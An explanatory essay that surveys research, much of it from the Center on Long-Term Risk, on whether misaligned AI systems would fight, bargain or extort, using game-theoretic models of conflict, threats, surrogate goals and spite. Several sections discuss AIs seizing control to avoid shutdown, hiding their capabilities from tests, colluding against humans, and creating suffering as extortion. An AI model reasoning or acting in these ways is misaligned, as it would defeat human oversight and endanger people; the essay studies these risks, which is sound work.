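# How AI misalignment bears on the risk of conflict between AI systems

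## What Clifton's agenda asked about misaligned AI

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals people want them to pursue. A misaligned system pursues goals that its overseers do not want. Most writing about misalignment is about humans losing control of one powerful system. A smaller literature considers a world with several powerful systems, some or all of them misaligned, that might come into destructive conflict with humans, aligned AI systems or each other. Much of it comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Jesse Clifton, a researcher at CLR, framed the problem as four open questions in a research agenda.

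### The agenda and what it means by cooperation failure

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, proposed research on how to avoid conflict between transformative AI systems. The agenda first came out in December 2019 as a series of forum posts under the name of the Effective Altruism Foundation, then CLR's parent organisation. CLR dates it to January 2020 on its website, presumably for the standalone document.

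Transformative AI, a term Clifton takes from Holden Karnofsky, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It could be a single agent with its own plans or a collection of narrow but powerful tools that people use.

Clifton defines a cooperation failure as a potentially catastrophic inefficiency in dealings among actors who have such AI. Examples are destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over a long time. These outcomes are inefficient because the parties end up with less than they could all have kept.

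Clifton uses Michael Macy and Andreas Flache's definition of a social dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if at least one of "greed" (T − R) and "fear" (P − S) is positive. Clifton gives three standard cases.

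| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | −1 | 1 | −10 | 1 | −9 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma defection pays whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players get −2 each when −1 each was available. Stag Hunt has no greed in it, but players who distrust each other can still get stuck at 1 instead of 3. Chicken is the game of two drivers heading straight at each other, where each wants the other to swerve. If both randomise in such a way that neither can gain by changing the odds, each drives on one time in ten, and they crash one time in a hundred. (With these payoffs 2R only equals T + S, so Chicken narrowly misses the definition as written. Nothing later depends on it.)

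Humans have always had such failures, but Clifton expects AI to raise the stakes because the losses may grow with the capabilities of the parties. AI may also change how the parties interact strategically, since AI systems may be better than people at binding themselves to a course of action, modifying themselves or building successors, and modelling one another. These failures don't require misalignment because, as Clifton says, humans using powerful AI tools could fail in the same ways. The research itself also carries a risk, since a better understanding of credible commitment could make threats more effective as well as peace deals.

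### Why a group concerned with suffering studies conflict

CLR's interest in failed alignment is older than the agenda. When the group was called the Foundational Research Institute, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that a badly designed superintelligence could cause outcomes worse than extinction. They extend to civilisations the common view that some fates are worse than death. They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, so even a small fraction living in terrible conditions would outweigh every atrocity in history.

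They describe several ways in which a superintelligence could cause this:

- Suffering subroutines: the AI builds worker programs that can feel pain, because pain turns out to be an efficient way to steer behaviour.
- Mind crime: the AI runs simulations detailed enough to contain conscious beings, and mistreats or discards them.
- Flawed realisation: the AI gets human values mostly right, but with an error that drastically changes the result.

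An AI that is indifferent to suffering could produce suffering subroutines or mind crime as a by-product. Mind crime could also arise from conflict, because a superintelligence in a dispute with someone who cares about suffering could create large numbers of suffering minds as a means of extortion.

For Sotala and Gloor, this is mostly an argument for ordinary alignment work, since few people want astronomical suffering and an aligned AI would presumably try to prevent it. They also recommend fail-safes, such as a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. But if the fallback goal is to reduce suffering, any other superintelligences would have a reason to create suffering in order to coerce the AI. They also mention a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky to leave a full description of human values out of the AI. An accidental change of sign in its goals could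 then not make it pursue the worst outcomes, and an extortionist would have less to threaten.

The paper lists mechanisms but does not estimate how likely any of them is. Much depends on whether digital minds can suffer at all, which remains unresolved. Sotala and Gloor nevertheless consider s-risks about as likely as extinction. CLR's later writing is more cautious. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and bases the case for working on them partly on how few people do.

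DiGiovanni also uses a different definition of s-risks, namely events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the future suffering one would expect and could influence. Suppose humans settle a million planets, each with about as much suffering as Earth has today. If that suffering is severe enough, the outcome is an s-risk under the 2017 definition, but it might not be under the later one if one already expected something similar.

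The guide sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects of some other project, and natural ones happen without any agent's involvement, like the suffering of wild animals. Agential s-risks, including those from conflict, are caused deliberately. DiGiovanni gives three reasons why an AI might create suffering on purpose. Its training may have given it malevolent or vengeful preferences, it may be a near miss (an AI whose values are almost right but contain an error that makes it seek suffering), or it may be in conflict with other AIs. In a conflict, each AI may create suffering as a tactic even if none of them wants it for its own sake, and all of them may regret the result.

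CLR treats conflict as a way failed alignment could end worse than extinction, mainly because an AI that wants concessions from an opponent who cares about suffering has a reason to hurt others deliberately. An indifferent AI that simply wins has little reason to do so.

### Section 2.3 of the agenda

The agenda covers misalignment in one short section, 2.3. Clifton starts from Paul Christiano's definition of the alignment problem as the problem of building powerful AI that is aligned with its operators. Christiano calls this property intent alignment, meaning that the AI is trying to do what its overseers want. Clifton also mentions related terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the value loading problem (how to give an AI goals compatible with human goals) and the control problem (how to control a powerful AI).

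Christiano defines alignment relative to particular people. An AI that faithfully serves one government is aligned with that government, and may be at odds with an AI that faithfully serves another. So an AI that this literature calls "aligned" need not be peaceful, or even good.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. If that is true, greater intelligence does not ensure good goals, and very capable misaligned systems are possible. It then makes sense to ask how they would behave towards others.

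Clifton remarks that few detailed descriptions of a future with misaligned AI exist, and names three exceptions. One of them, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), has two parts. In the first, society gets better at pursuing what it can measure, and humans gradually lose control of events. Police forces, for example, reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints and hiding their failures. In the second, training produces AI systems that seek influence. They behave well while that is to their advantage, and then many fail together at a moment of vulnerability, such as a war between states or a serious cyberattack. Afterwards, a number of powerful influence-seeking systems remain, too sophisticated to remove. Christiano does not describe how these systems would deal with each other, which is what someone studying conflict would want to know.

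*The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (Dai and Kokotajlo, 2019), which Wei Dai wrote and Daniel Kokotajlo later joined to maintain, lists several dozen ways AI could go wrong. These include a sign error that reverses an AI's goals, values that drift as an AI modifies itself, and a competitive advantage for goal-directed AIs that coordinate easily. The entry closest to Clifton's subject is about commitment races, in which parties rush to bind themselves to demands before their rivals do. It was added only in February 2020, after Clifton's agenda had come out.

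Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) comes closest to addressing conflict between AIs, since the chapter includes scenarios with varying numbers of them. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), a summary of the chapter, Sotala points out that an AI may turn on its creators only to gain enough autonomy to resist takeover by other, more powerful AIs, rather than to take over the world. If so, the presence of rivals gives an AI a reason to rebel, and perhaps to rebel early.

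Clifton asks four questions about misaligned AI. The first is whether misalignment is more likely to be a near miss or an extreme departure from human goals, such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The answer affects what an opponent could threaten. Threatening to hurt people would not work on a paperclip maximiser, because it does not care about them. An AI that cares about conscious beings in a distorted way could be extorted like this, much like Sotala and Gloor's fallback AI. A near miss may also be dangerous even without an opponent, if the distortion concerns suffering itself.

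Clifton also asks whether human-aligned systems could cooperate with misaligned ones, citing Shulman (2010). In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman says that how likely an AI is to attack depends on how well it expects to do by cooperating, compared with how well it expects to do if aggression succeeds or fails. Suppose the AI values victory at 1 and defeat at 0, expects to get c from cooperating, and wins a fight with probability p. It does better by attacking only if p is greater than c. An AI that is easily satisfied has a c close to 1, so it would need to be almost sure of winning. Shulman therefore suggests that, if developers cannot build robustly safe AI, they might build systems with modest demands and make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what the AI gets from cooperation and what it gets from successful aggression.

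If aligned and misaligned systems can strike deals, humanity may lose only a share of the future to a misaligned system. If they cannot, a single misaligned rival could draw a well-aligned system into a war. Even parties that would both gain from a deal may fail to reach one, for instance because neither can trust the other to keep it.

Clifton next asks whether outright misaligned AI systems might be deployed alongside aligned ones, or whether aligned systems might become misaligned later by failing to preserve their original goals. Stephen Omohundro had argued that AI systems will try to preserve their goals, since an agent judges any change to itself by its current goals. If so, drift should be rare among systems capable enough to prevent it, but less capable systems could still drift. The timing matters for defence because tests before deployment might catch a system that is misaligned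 from the start, whereas a system that drifts does so after people have come to trust it, and perhaps after other AIs have made agreements that depend on its old goals. Christiano's influence-seekers fit neither case well, because they are misaligned all along but look aligned until it suits them to stop. This third possibility seems at least as important as Clifton's two.

Clifton's last question is what kinds of cooperation failure each of these scenarios would bring. A paperclip maximiser that faces an aligned AI might fight it for resources or extort it. Two near misses with slightly different errors might have much in common and still come into conflict over their differences. A misaligned AI that has already defeated every rival has nobody left to fight, which is why Clifton says elsewhere in the agenda that a single dominant actor seems at first to pose less risk of conflict. Clifton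 does not try to answer this question here, and most of the agenda covers technical questions about credibility, bargaining and decision theory.

People who have worked on these questions disagree about nearly all of them. Some think sufficiently capable AI systems will settle their disputes whatever their goals are, while others think capability alone does not secure peace. Some fear that partial alignment may be worse than none. Others think solving alignment would remove most of the risk of conflict, but CLR's researchers think conflict needs separate research.

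## Would misaligned AI systems fight or reach a settlement?

### Who would face whom

A misaligned AI could come into conflict with an aligned AI, with another misaligned AI, or with humans who have no comparable AI on their side. An aligned AI could bargain on humans' behalf with abilities that match its opponent's. Two misaligned AIs may not disagree about humans, in which case humans would be bystanders to their conflict. Humans on their own would have to negotiate with a system they may not understand and that may keep getting stronger.

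Which of these happens depends largely on Clifton's third question, whether developers deploy misaligned systems alongside aligned ones or aligned systems drift out of alignment later. If several developers release powerful systems at about the same time and only some get alignment right, aligned and misaligned systems will coexist from the start, and each can prepare for the other. If no developer gets alignment right, any conflict between AIs will be between misaligned ones. If one of several aligned systems drifts, any conflict will again be between aligned and misaligned systems, but without advance warning. If copies of a single model do most of the world's AI work and all drift in the same way, humans could end up with no aligned AI to represent them.

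Goal drift may be rare if AI systems protect their goals, as Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008). But a system with bad goals will protect those too, so the argument mostly suggests that misalignment, where it occurs, will be present from the start. Omohundro also allows for exceptional systems that would want to change their goals, and bargaining could give a system a reason to do so. If nobody believes an AI's promises, it might rewrite its goals so that it wants to keep its word.

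Saklakov (2026) mentions in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* that two misaligned AIs might join forces against humans or compete with each other, but leaves the analysis to later work.

### The case for a settlement

Fighting destroys resources that the parties could have divided between them. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so two capable AIs should both prefer some division to a war, however strange their goals are. In the talk *Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2009) saw the waste of rivalry as a reason for AI systems to coexist peacefully.

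Humans also know that war is wasteful and fight anyway, but on the optimistic view, advanced AIs would have better tools for avoiding it. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a 2022 post by Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, describes two. AIs could copy themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until satisfied about what commitments the originals have made. They could also do a "value handshake", in which they jointly build a successor whose goal is to follow their treaty, so that neither has to trust the other to keep its word.

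Game theory gives this view some support. Clifton cites a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues for games in which the players have no secrets from each other. If the players can make binding conditional commitments and randomise jointly, any efficient outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone can be an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton showed that an efficient equilibrium also exists when players have secrets, if each can disclose its secrets on condition that the other side commits to a particular agreement.

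Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with each other. The hypothesis is about their ability to cooperate and does not imply that they would cooperate with anyone weaker. Misaligned AIs that could trust each other completely would also be very good at colluding against humans. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a formal model in which rational agents trade only when it gains them more than taking the resources by force. Agents in the model leave humans alone only if they value the regions where humans live.

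So peace among AIs might do nothing to prevent human extinction. It could still matter a great deal to CLR, because AIs that have settled their disputes have less reason to create suffering as a means of extortion.

### How rational parties can miss a deal

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10. A then expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

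The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states would ever fail to settle within such a range. Clifton and co-authors build on his answer. They argue informally that their list of causes is complete for agents that maximise expected utility, apart from a few implausible edge cases.

Private information is one reason AI systems might fight instead of settling. Suppose two systems dispute something worth 100, and each puts its own chance of winning a fight at 0.7. If each expects 60 after subtracting its losses from fighting, each will demand at least 60, and no split can give both that much. Talking may not help, because a weak system has as much reason to claim strength as a strong one.

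A fight can also happen when neither side is overconfident. Suppose A knows that B is either weak, so that A would win with probability 0.6, or strong, so that A would win with probability 0.4. A strong B expects 50 from a fight and will refuse anything less. A can offer 50, which B will accept either way, or 30, which only a weak B will accept. If A thinks there is a 75% chance that B is weak, offering 30 gives A an average of 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60, while offering 50 gives A 50. A therefore rationally offers 30 and accepts a 25% risk of war.

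If B could prove its strength, the problem would go away. Sometimes the ability to prove strength is enough to make parties disclose it. The strongest parties reveal their strength first, then the next strongest, until the others infer that any party still silent is weak. But this can fail when proving strength would also expose a vulnerability or a secret weapon. Inspection by copies of the parties could help, if the copies report back only what the parties need for a deal.

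The second cause is an inability to commit. Suppose the prize pays out next year, and by then A's chance of winning will have risen to 0.9. A will then expect 80 from a fight, so B can hope for at most 20. B expects 30 from attacking today, so it attacks. Both would have preferred a binding 60–40 split, but A cannot commit to one. Similarly, the parties could draw lots for a prize they cannot divide, but the loser would have no reason to respect the draw.

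Incompatible commitments can cause a fight even when both sides know all the odds and can bind themselves perfectly. If A commits to accepting no less than 65 before learning that B has committed to no less than 45, the two demands add up to 110 and they fight. This is a version of Chicken. Greater credibility doesn't remove the danger, since each party may have to commit while still unsure what the other has done. Clifton suggests layered commitments, under which parties whose demands clash must bargain again before fighting. Safe Pareto improvements serve a similar purpose, and either measure would have to be in place before the clash.

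These explanations all assume that fighting hurts both sides by their own standards. A spiteful AI might mind the damage less, which would narrow the range of possible deals.

### Why advanced AI might still fight

Clifton and co-authors give three reasons why AIs might not overcome these obstacles. The first is competitive pressure early on. AIs that are opaque to each other might be able to design more transparent successors, but if that takes time, an AI that stops to do it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. The second is the order in which abilities develop. Early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or examine an opponent's inner workings, in which case they may not be much better than humans at avoiding war. The third reason would apply even to very advanced systems. A huge and complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight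 may depend on so many things that the only way to find out is to run resource-intensive simulations of it, and others may be unable to verify what it discloses.

The first two reasons seem stronger to me than the third for any conflict in the near future, but they are also temporary.

Even if the super-cooperative hypothesis is right about the most advanced systems, a war could break out before any exist. Clifton warns that partial progress might even increase the losses from conflict, because systems can use credibility to make threats as well as treaties.

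### Humans against a misaligned AI

Under Shulman's 2010 condition, an AI gains by attacking only if its chance of winning exceeds the value it expects from cooperation. A weaker AI is therefore less likely to attack, as well as less likely to win if it does. How much humans would have to offer an AI to cooperate depends heavily on its attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) illustrates this with an AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources linearly, humans must offer it more than half the universe.

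Now suppose the AI values each extra dollar less than the last, with utility u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) for wealth of w dollars. Even if it sees only a 51% chance that humans will pay, an offer of about $394 is enough, or roughly 10 cents a day. If the coefficient is 10,000 times smaller, the price rises to about $3.94 million, which Forethought still considers affordable for a very capable system. The deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so an AI that is nearly certain to win will not take it.

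Saklakov reaches a gloomier conclusion with a model in which the two sides can't bargain and a takeover always succeeds. An AI earns a reward r at each step and discounts future rewards by a factor γ. Humans shut it down with probability p at each step. Seizing control prevents this but carries a one-off penalty C. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, seizing control is worth 99r − C and cooperating is worth about 50r, so the AI rebels unless C exceeds about 49r. Saklakov also proves that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by rebelling, because humans who foresee the rebellion will try to shut the AI down first.

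Much of this follows from the model's assumptions. If a failed takeover could leave the AI with nothing, the same AI would need about a 51% chance of success even if the attempt itself caused no losses. The model in effect describes a commitment problem, because if humans could credibly promise never to shut the AI down, cooperation would be worth 100r and the AI would have no reason to rebel.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the bargaining account of war to AIs that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with those of humans. The analysis excludes much stronger systems because parties so unequal in power do not bargain. Goldstein argues that the usual causes of war would be unusually strong between humans and AIs. Benchmark scores do not translate into odds of victory, there are no earlier wars to learn from, and the two sides may analyse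 the same evidence differently. Humans may also be overconfident because many doubt that AIs could ever be real opponents.

Shifts in power also make a settlement harder. As in the example where A's strength grows, humans who expect AIs to become much stronger have a reason to strike early, and AIs that expect such an attack have a reason to strike first. Some compromises would also shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and humans who allow an AI to improve itself make it stronger. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often reach a bargain when power shifts gradually, so the argument is strongest if AI capabilities rise in sudden jumps.

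Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or avoid certain weapons because each side has something similar to lose. AIs may have no civilians or territory, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein's proposals include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, increasing trade, and giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war could stop at its border.

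### A peace that leaves humans worse off

Avoiding war would not guarantee humans a good outcome. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, examines the hope that humans and AIs will stay on good terms because they need each other. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners mutualism. Mohseni argues that bargaining guarantees humans only what they would have if talks broke down, and that a powerful AI can push this fallback well below what humans had before AI existed.

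In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans get at least a share x̄, which keeps human labour and institutions going. With less than that, it produces only a fraction θ of its full output. Humans need a share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI. For an AI that cares nothing for humans, Mohseni proves that some division leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other if and only if

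θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

If humans need a tenth of all resources, and x̄ is smaller than that, the AI must lose more than a tenth of its output without them. Its capability does not otherwise matter, because greater capability raises the value of human help and of working alone by the same proportion.

Once the AI can do everything itself (θ = 1), humans can keep their old standard of living only if the damage they could do to it, as a fraction of its potential output, exceeds x_h. A fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction as the AI grows more capable. Even an AI that still depends on humans may give them little if it has nearly all the bargaining power, since it then needs to give them only enough to keep them working or what they would get from a breakdown, whichever is more.

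Without leverage, humans have to rely on the AI caring about them. Let α be the weight it gives to human welfare, from 0 to 1, and κ its output per unit of resources. If θ = 1, Mohseni shows that α must be at least κx_h / (κx_h + b_H), where b_H is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model. With x_h at 0.1, the minimum α is 0.61 when κ is 10 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. These figures depend on an arbitrary choice of units, but the minimum approaches 1, or perfect alignment, if the AI's use for resources keeps growing relative to human needs. It stays lower if the AI's goals are easy to satisfy, or if technology reduces the resources needed to support humans as fast as the AI's use for them grows.

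Two further results bear on Goldstein's concerns. Humans who can still halt AI development may do so, even though both sides would lose, if they expect worse terms later and the AI cannot commit to better ones. But if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, capable AIs have a reason to hide their abilities, whether or not they are aligned. Mohseni proves that all highly capable AIs will hide their abilities under certain conditions, including that hiding is easy enough and such AIs are not too common. Tests would then fail to reveal which AIs are highly capable, which is the information humans most need.

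Mohseni also shows how a population of AIs could become misaligned without any single system changing its goals. Suppose variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and aligned variants give humans a tenth of their resources while misaligned ones give nothing. Misaligned variants then spread unless the expected penalty (the chance of detection times the fraction of resources that monitors remove) is at least 0.1. If the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. With an initial expected penalty of 0.25, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than 60% of the population and take over if they make up more. This drift can happen even if systems guard their goals, as Omohundro argues they will.

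In these theorems, Mohseni assumes but does not prove that AIs will become independent of humans and that humans will lose the ability to do AIs serious harm. Matthew Barnett has objected that an AI with no need of humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that humans lose nothing if the AI can get all it wants without affecting what they have. But an AI with insatiable goals would eventually want the land, energy and materials that humans live on, and could get them by outbidding humans, without starting a war.

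## Which kinds of misalignment make conflict worse?

The bargaining examples above assumed that each side cares only about its own share of the prize. That assumption fits an AI that is indifferent to humans, like the paperclip maximiser. It fits a near miss less well, because a near miss cares about people in a distorted way, and it doesn't fit a malicious AI, which wants someone else to lose. An indifferent AI could still kill everyone, but for anyone mainly worried about astronomical suffering, indifference may be the least bad way for alignment to fail.

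### Near misses

Brian Tomasik explains the worry about near misses in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. Human values are a tiny part of the space of possible goals. An AI that misses them by a wide margin has no particular reason to create anything like a person or an animal. As developers push an AI's goals closer to human ones, the AI becomes more likely to create vast numbers of minds that can suffer, and it may get something wrong about them.

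In Tomasik's first example, SignFlip, an AI has a perfect representation V of human values and instructions to maximise it. A cosmic ray then flips a sign in its memory, so the AI maximises −V and produces the worst possible outcome by human standards. Error-correcting memory would correct the flipped sign, but people make sign errors too. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign wrote that a phishing email was "legitimate" when he meant "illegitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

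The second example, MisconfiguredMinds, is perhaps slightly more realistic. Humans ask for a universe full of happy creatures, but the AI slightly misunderstands what a happy mind is and creates vast numbers of minds with severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. The suffering would be far less concentrated than in SignFlip because the AI isn't trying to cause it. Neither example involves conflict, so a near miss could cause enormous suffering even in a world with only one AI.

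SignFlip also makes the outcome worse the more accurately people specify their values. If they convince an AI's developers that insects matter, an AI with a flipped sign will torment insects as well. Tomasik illustrates this with rough numbers. He assumes that the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering that could be created. An AI that opposes suffering can then prevent at most that one millionth, whereas an AI with a flipped sign would create the maximum. If giving an AI a concern for suffering brings more than a one-in-a-million chance of SignFlip, it does more harm than good in expectation. At a chance of one in 100,000, the expected harm is ten times the most suffering that the concern could prevent.

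Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not conclude that concern for suffering is harmful. The result depends entirely on two invented numbers. A complete reversal of an AI's goals is also probably easier to catch in testing than a subtle error like the one in MisconfiguredMinds.

The same essay compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and peaks somewhere in between. The risk is about zero with no alignment research, because nobody points AI towards human values, and zero again with perfect alignment research. More research therefore raises the risk until the peak and lowers it after that, but nobody knows where the peak is.

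The curve leaves out every other source of suffering, and Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall. A paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in agony if the computations were useful to it, while the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst forms of pain. A near miss might also misunderstand sentience and create far fewer sentient beings than an aligned AI would. SignFlip and similar scenarios could be bad enough to outweigh all this even if they are very unlikely. Tomasik has no firm opinion, but does think that research aimed specifically at avoiding near misses would help more than a general increase or decrease in alignment research.

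### Threats against human values

An AI's goals also determine what an opponent can threaten it with. Clifton's agenda models this with a game in which a threatener can commit to hurting a target unless the target hands something over. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Without a threat, both get 0.

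Let q be the chance that the target gives in. Threatening pays if

5q − 2(1 − q) > 0,

or q > 2/7, which is about 29%. A target that is known to refuse is therefore safe from a threatener who only wants concessions. The worst outcomes come from uncertainty. Suppose half of all targets give in and the threatener cannot tell which. A threat then earns it 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 on average, so it threatens everyone and carries out half of its threats. Targets lose 7.5 on average.

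The game assumes that the threatener can commit to carrying out its threat. Without that commitment, it has no reason to follow through after a refusal, because it would lose 2 and the target has already made its choice. But Clifton points out that people often punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Players still regularly reject unfair offers. AI systems could pick up similar habits from training with other agents, and their threats might then be credible without any commitment.

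The same payoffs can describe very different events. If the target is a paperclip maximiser, the loss of 10 might be a demolished factory, and nobody needs to suffer. If the target cares about people, the loss could be millions of people in pain, and even an indifferent AI could threaten this because the threat works. Indifference therefore makes an AI less dangerous as a target but not as a threatener. In a world with one aligned AI and one indifferent AI, the indifferent AI could threaten to hurt people in order to coerce the aligned one.

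### Surrogate goals

One proposed defence against threats is to give the target an added goal that makes threats harmless if they are carried out against it. Caspar Oesterheld suggested this in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2016, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" a year later. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes the added goal as a "honeypot" for threats. For example, an AI might treat a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it would treat a threat to torture people. If the threat fails and the threatener follows through, it simulates clouds instead of torturing people.

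In Clifton's version of the game, the target sends a representative that acts as if it would lose 10 when someone attacks the surrogate goal, though the target actually loses nothing. The threatener loses 1.9 by attacking the surrogate goal and 2 by attacking the real one, so a rational threatener never has a reason to prefer the real goal. If half of all targets give in, their average loss falls from 7.5 to 2.5. They still lose 5 whenever they give in, because a surrogate goal only removes the harm from threats that fail. It also makes threats slightly more attractive, since threatening is now worthwhile if q, the chance that the target gives in, exceeds 27.5% instead of 28.6%.

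The small difference between 1.9 and 2 is hard to arrange in practice. Baumann (2019) points out in *Surrogate goals and private information* that the threatener may know things that the target doesn't, such as how much its reputation would suffer or how third parties would react if it carried out each threat. If a particular threatener would lose more by attacking the surrogate, it will go after the real goal. The target could choose a surrogate that threateners would lose so little by attacking that almost all of them prefer it. But if the loss falls to 0.5, making a threat is worthwhile as soon as the chance of surrender exceeds one in eleven, and the target will face more threats.

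The surrogate goal must also be credible. An AI's goals may be hard for outsiders to discern, and a threatener that suspects a trick will ignore the surrogate. The representative has to give in about as often as the target would have, because otherwise it either invites more threats or gives threateners a reason to go back to threatening the real goal. Clifton adds that an AI might protect its surrogate goal with a second surrogate, the second with a third, and so on. If each has to be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, the AI may end up conceding much more than it would have with a single surrogate.

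Surrogate goals also depend on the threatener wanting only the concession. Suppose the threatener values the target's real losses at a fifth of their size. If the target refuses, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out the threat and gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 from the target's loss of 10, so it breaks even. A more spiteful threatener gains from hurting the target even if the target is certain to refuse, and it would get no such satisfaction from attacking the surrogate.

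### Spite and a taste for risk

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as a desire to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. A spiteful agent might want to harm everyone, only members of some group, or only those it thinks have wronged it. The paper notes that few humans want to do great harm to others unconditionally, but that a desire for revenge is nearly universal. Revenge probably evolved because it deters attacks, yet people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence, and some religions have held that sinners deserve eternal torment. If AI systems learn similar tendencies from human behaviour, vengefulness may be a more realistic worry than a desire to harm everyone.

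Spite makes fighting more likely because a spiteful agent values its opponent's losses, which offset its own losses from a fight. In the earlier example, A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A expects 50 from a fight and B expects 30, so they can agree on any share for A between 50 and 70. If B instead subtracts A's payoff from its own, a fight is worth 30 − 50 = −20 to B. A settlement that gives A a share of x is worth (100 − x) − x = 100 − 2x to B. This is at least −20 only if x is at most 60, so the range of possible agreements shrinks to 50–60.

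If A is equally spiteful, it values a fight at 50 − 30 = 20 and a settlement at 2x − 100, so it won't accept less than 60. Only one split remains. In general, if each side gives the other's payoff a negative weight of s, the width of the range is

20 × (1 − s) / (1 + s).

With s at 0.5 it is about 7, and with s above 1 both sides would rather fight than accept any split.

When the range of deals both sides would accept is narrow, a small error can eliminate it. Suppose B thinks it has a 50% chance of winning instead of 40%. If neither side is spiteful, they can still agree on a share for A between 50 and 60. If B is spiteful with a weight of 1, it will accept at most 50 for A, which is also the least A will take, so only one deal is left. Spite may still help B if they settle, since with B's estimate at 40%, A can no longer get more than 60.

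Spite is one of several conflict-prone preferences that Clifton and co-authors discuss. Another is unforgivingness, where an agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Two unforgiving agents that prefer different settlements will behave as if they had made incompatible commitments. A taste for risk can also prevent a deal, and it may do so more easily than spite. Suppose A and B each have 10 and are competing for a prize of 100. A fight would use up what they have, leaving the winner with 100 and the loser with nothing. If A values its final wealth by its square, a 60% chance of winning is worth as much to it as a certain 77. Since A keeps its 10 if it settles, it will refuse any share of the prize below about 67. If A instead values its wealth by its square root, it is averse to risk and will settle for much less.

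| Preferences | Shares for A that both sides accept |
| --- | --- |
| Both neutral about risk, no spite | 50 to 70 |
| B spiteful (weight 1) | 50 to 60 |
| Both spiteful (weight 1) | 60 only |
| A risk-seeking | about 67 to 70 |
| Both risk-seeking | none |
| Both risk-averse | 26 to 94 |

The bottom row is another reason to favour Forethought's proposal to make AI systems averse to risk. But risk aversion only makes an agent more willing to settle. Spite makes an agent less willing to settle and also more dangerous after it wins, because a spiteful AI, unlike a risk-seeking one, may want to prolong a defeated opponent's suffering.

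### Signs of malice in language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has shifted its experimental work towards studying malice for this reason. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* warns that powerful AI systems with sadistic or spiteful traits could bring about outcomes much worse than the destruction of everything valuable, and that if alignment fails, it would be better for AIs to be indifferent to humans. CLR used to concentrate on suffering caused by conflict, but it now also studies motives for causing suffering outside conflict. It uses the idea of a persona, a set of character traits that tend to occur together in a language model's training text. Training that strengthens one trait may also strengthen the others, including traits that nobody trained for or tested.

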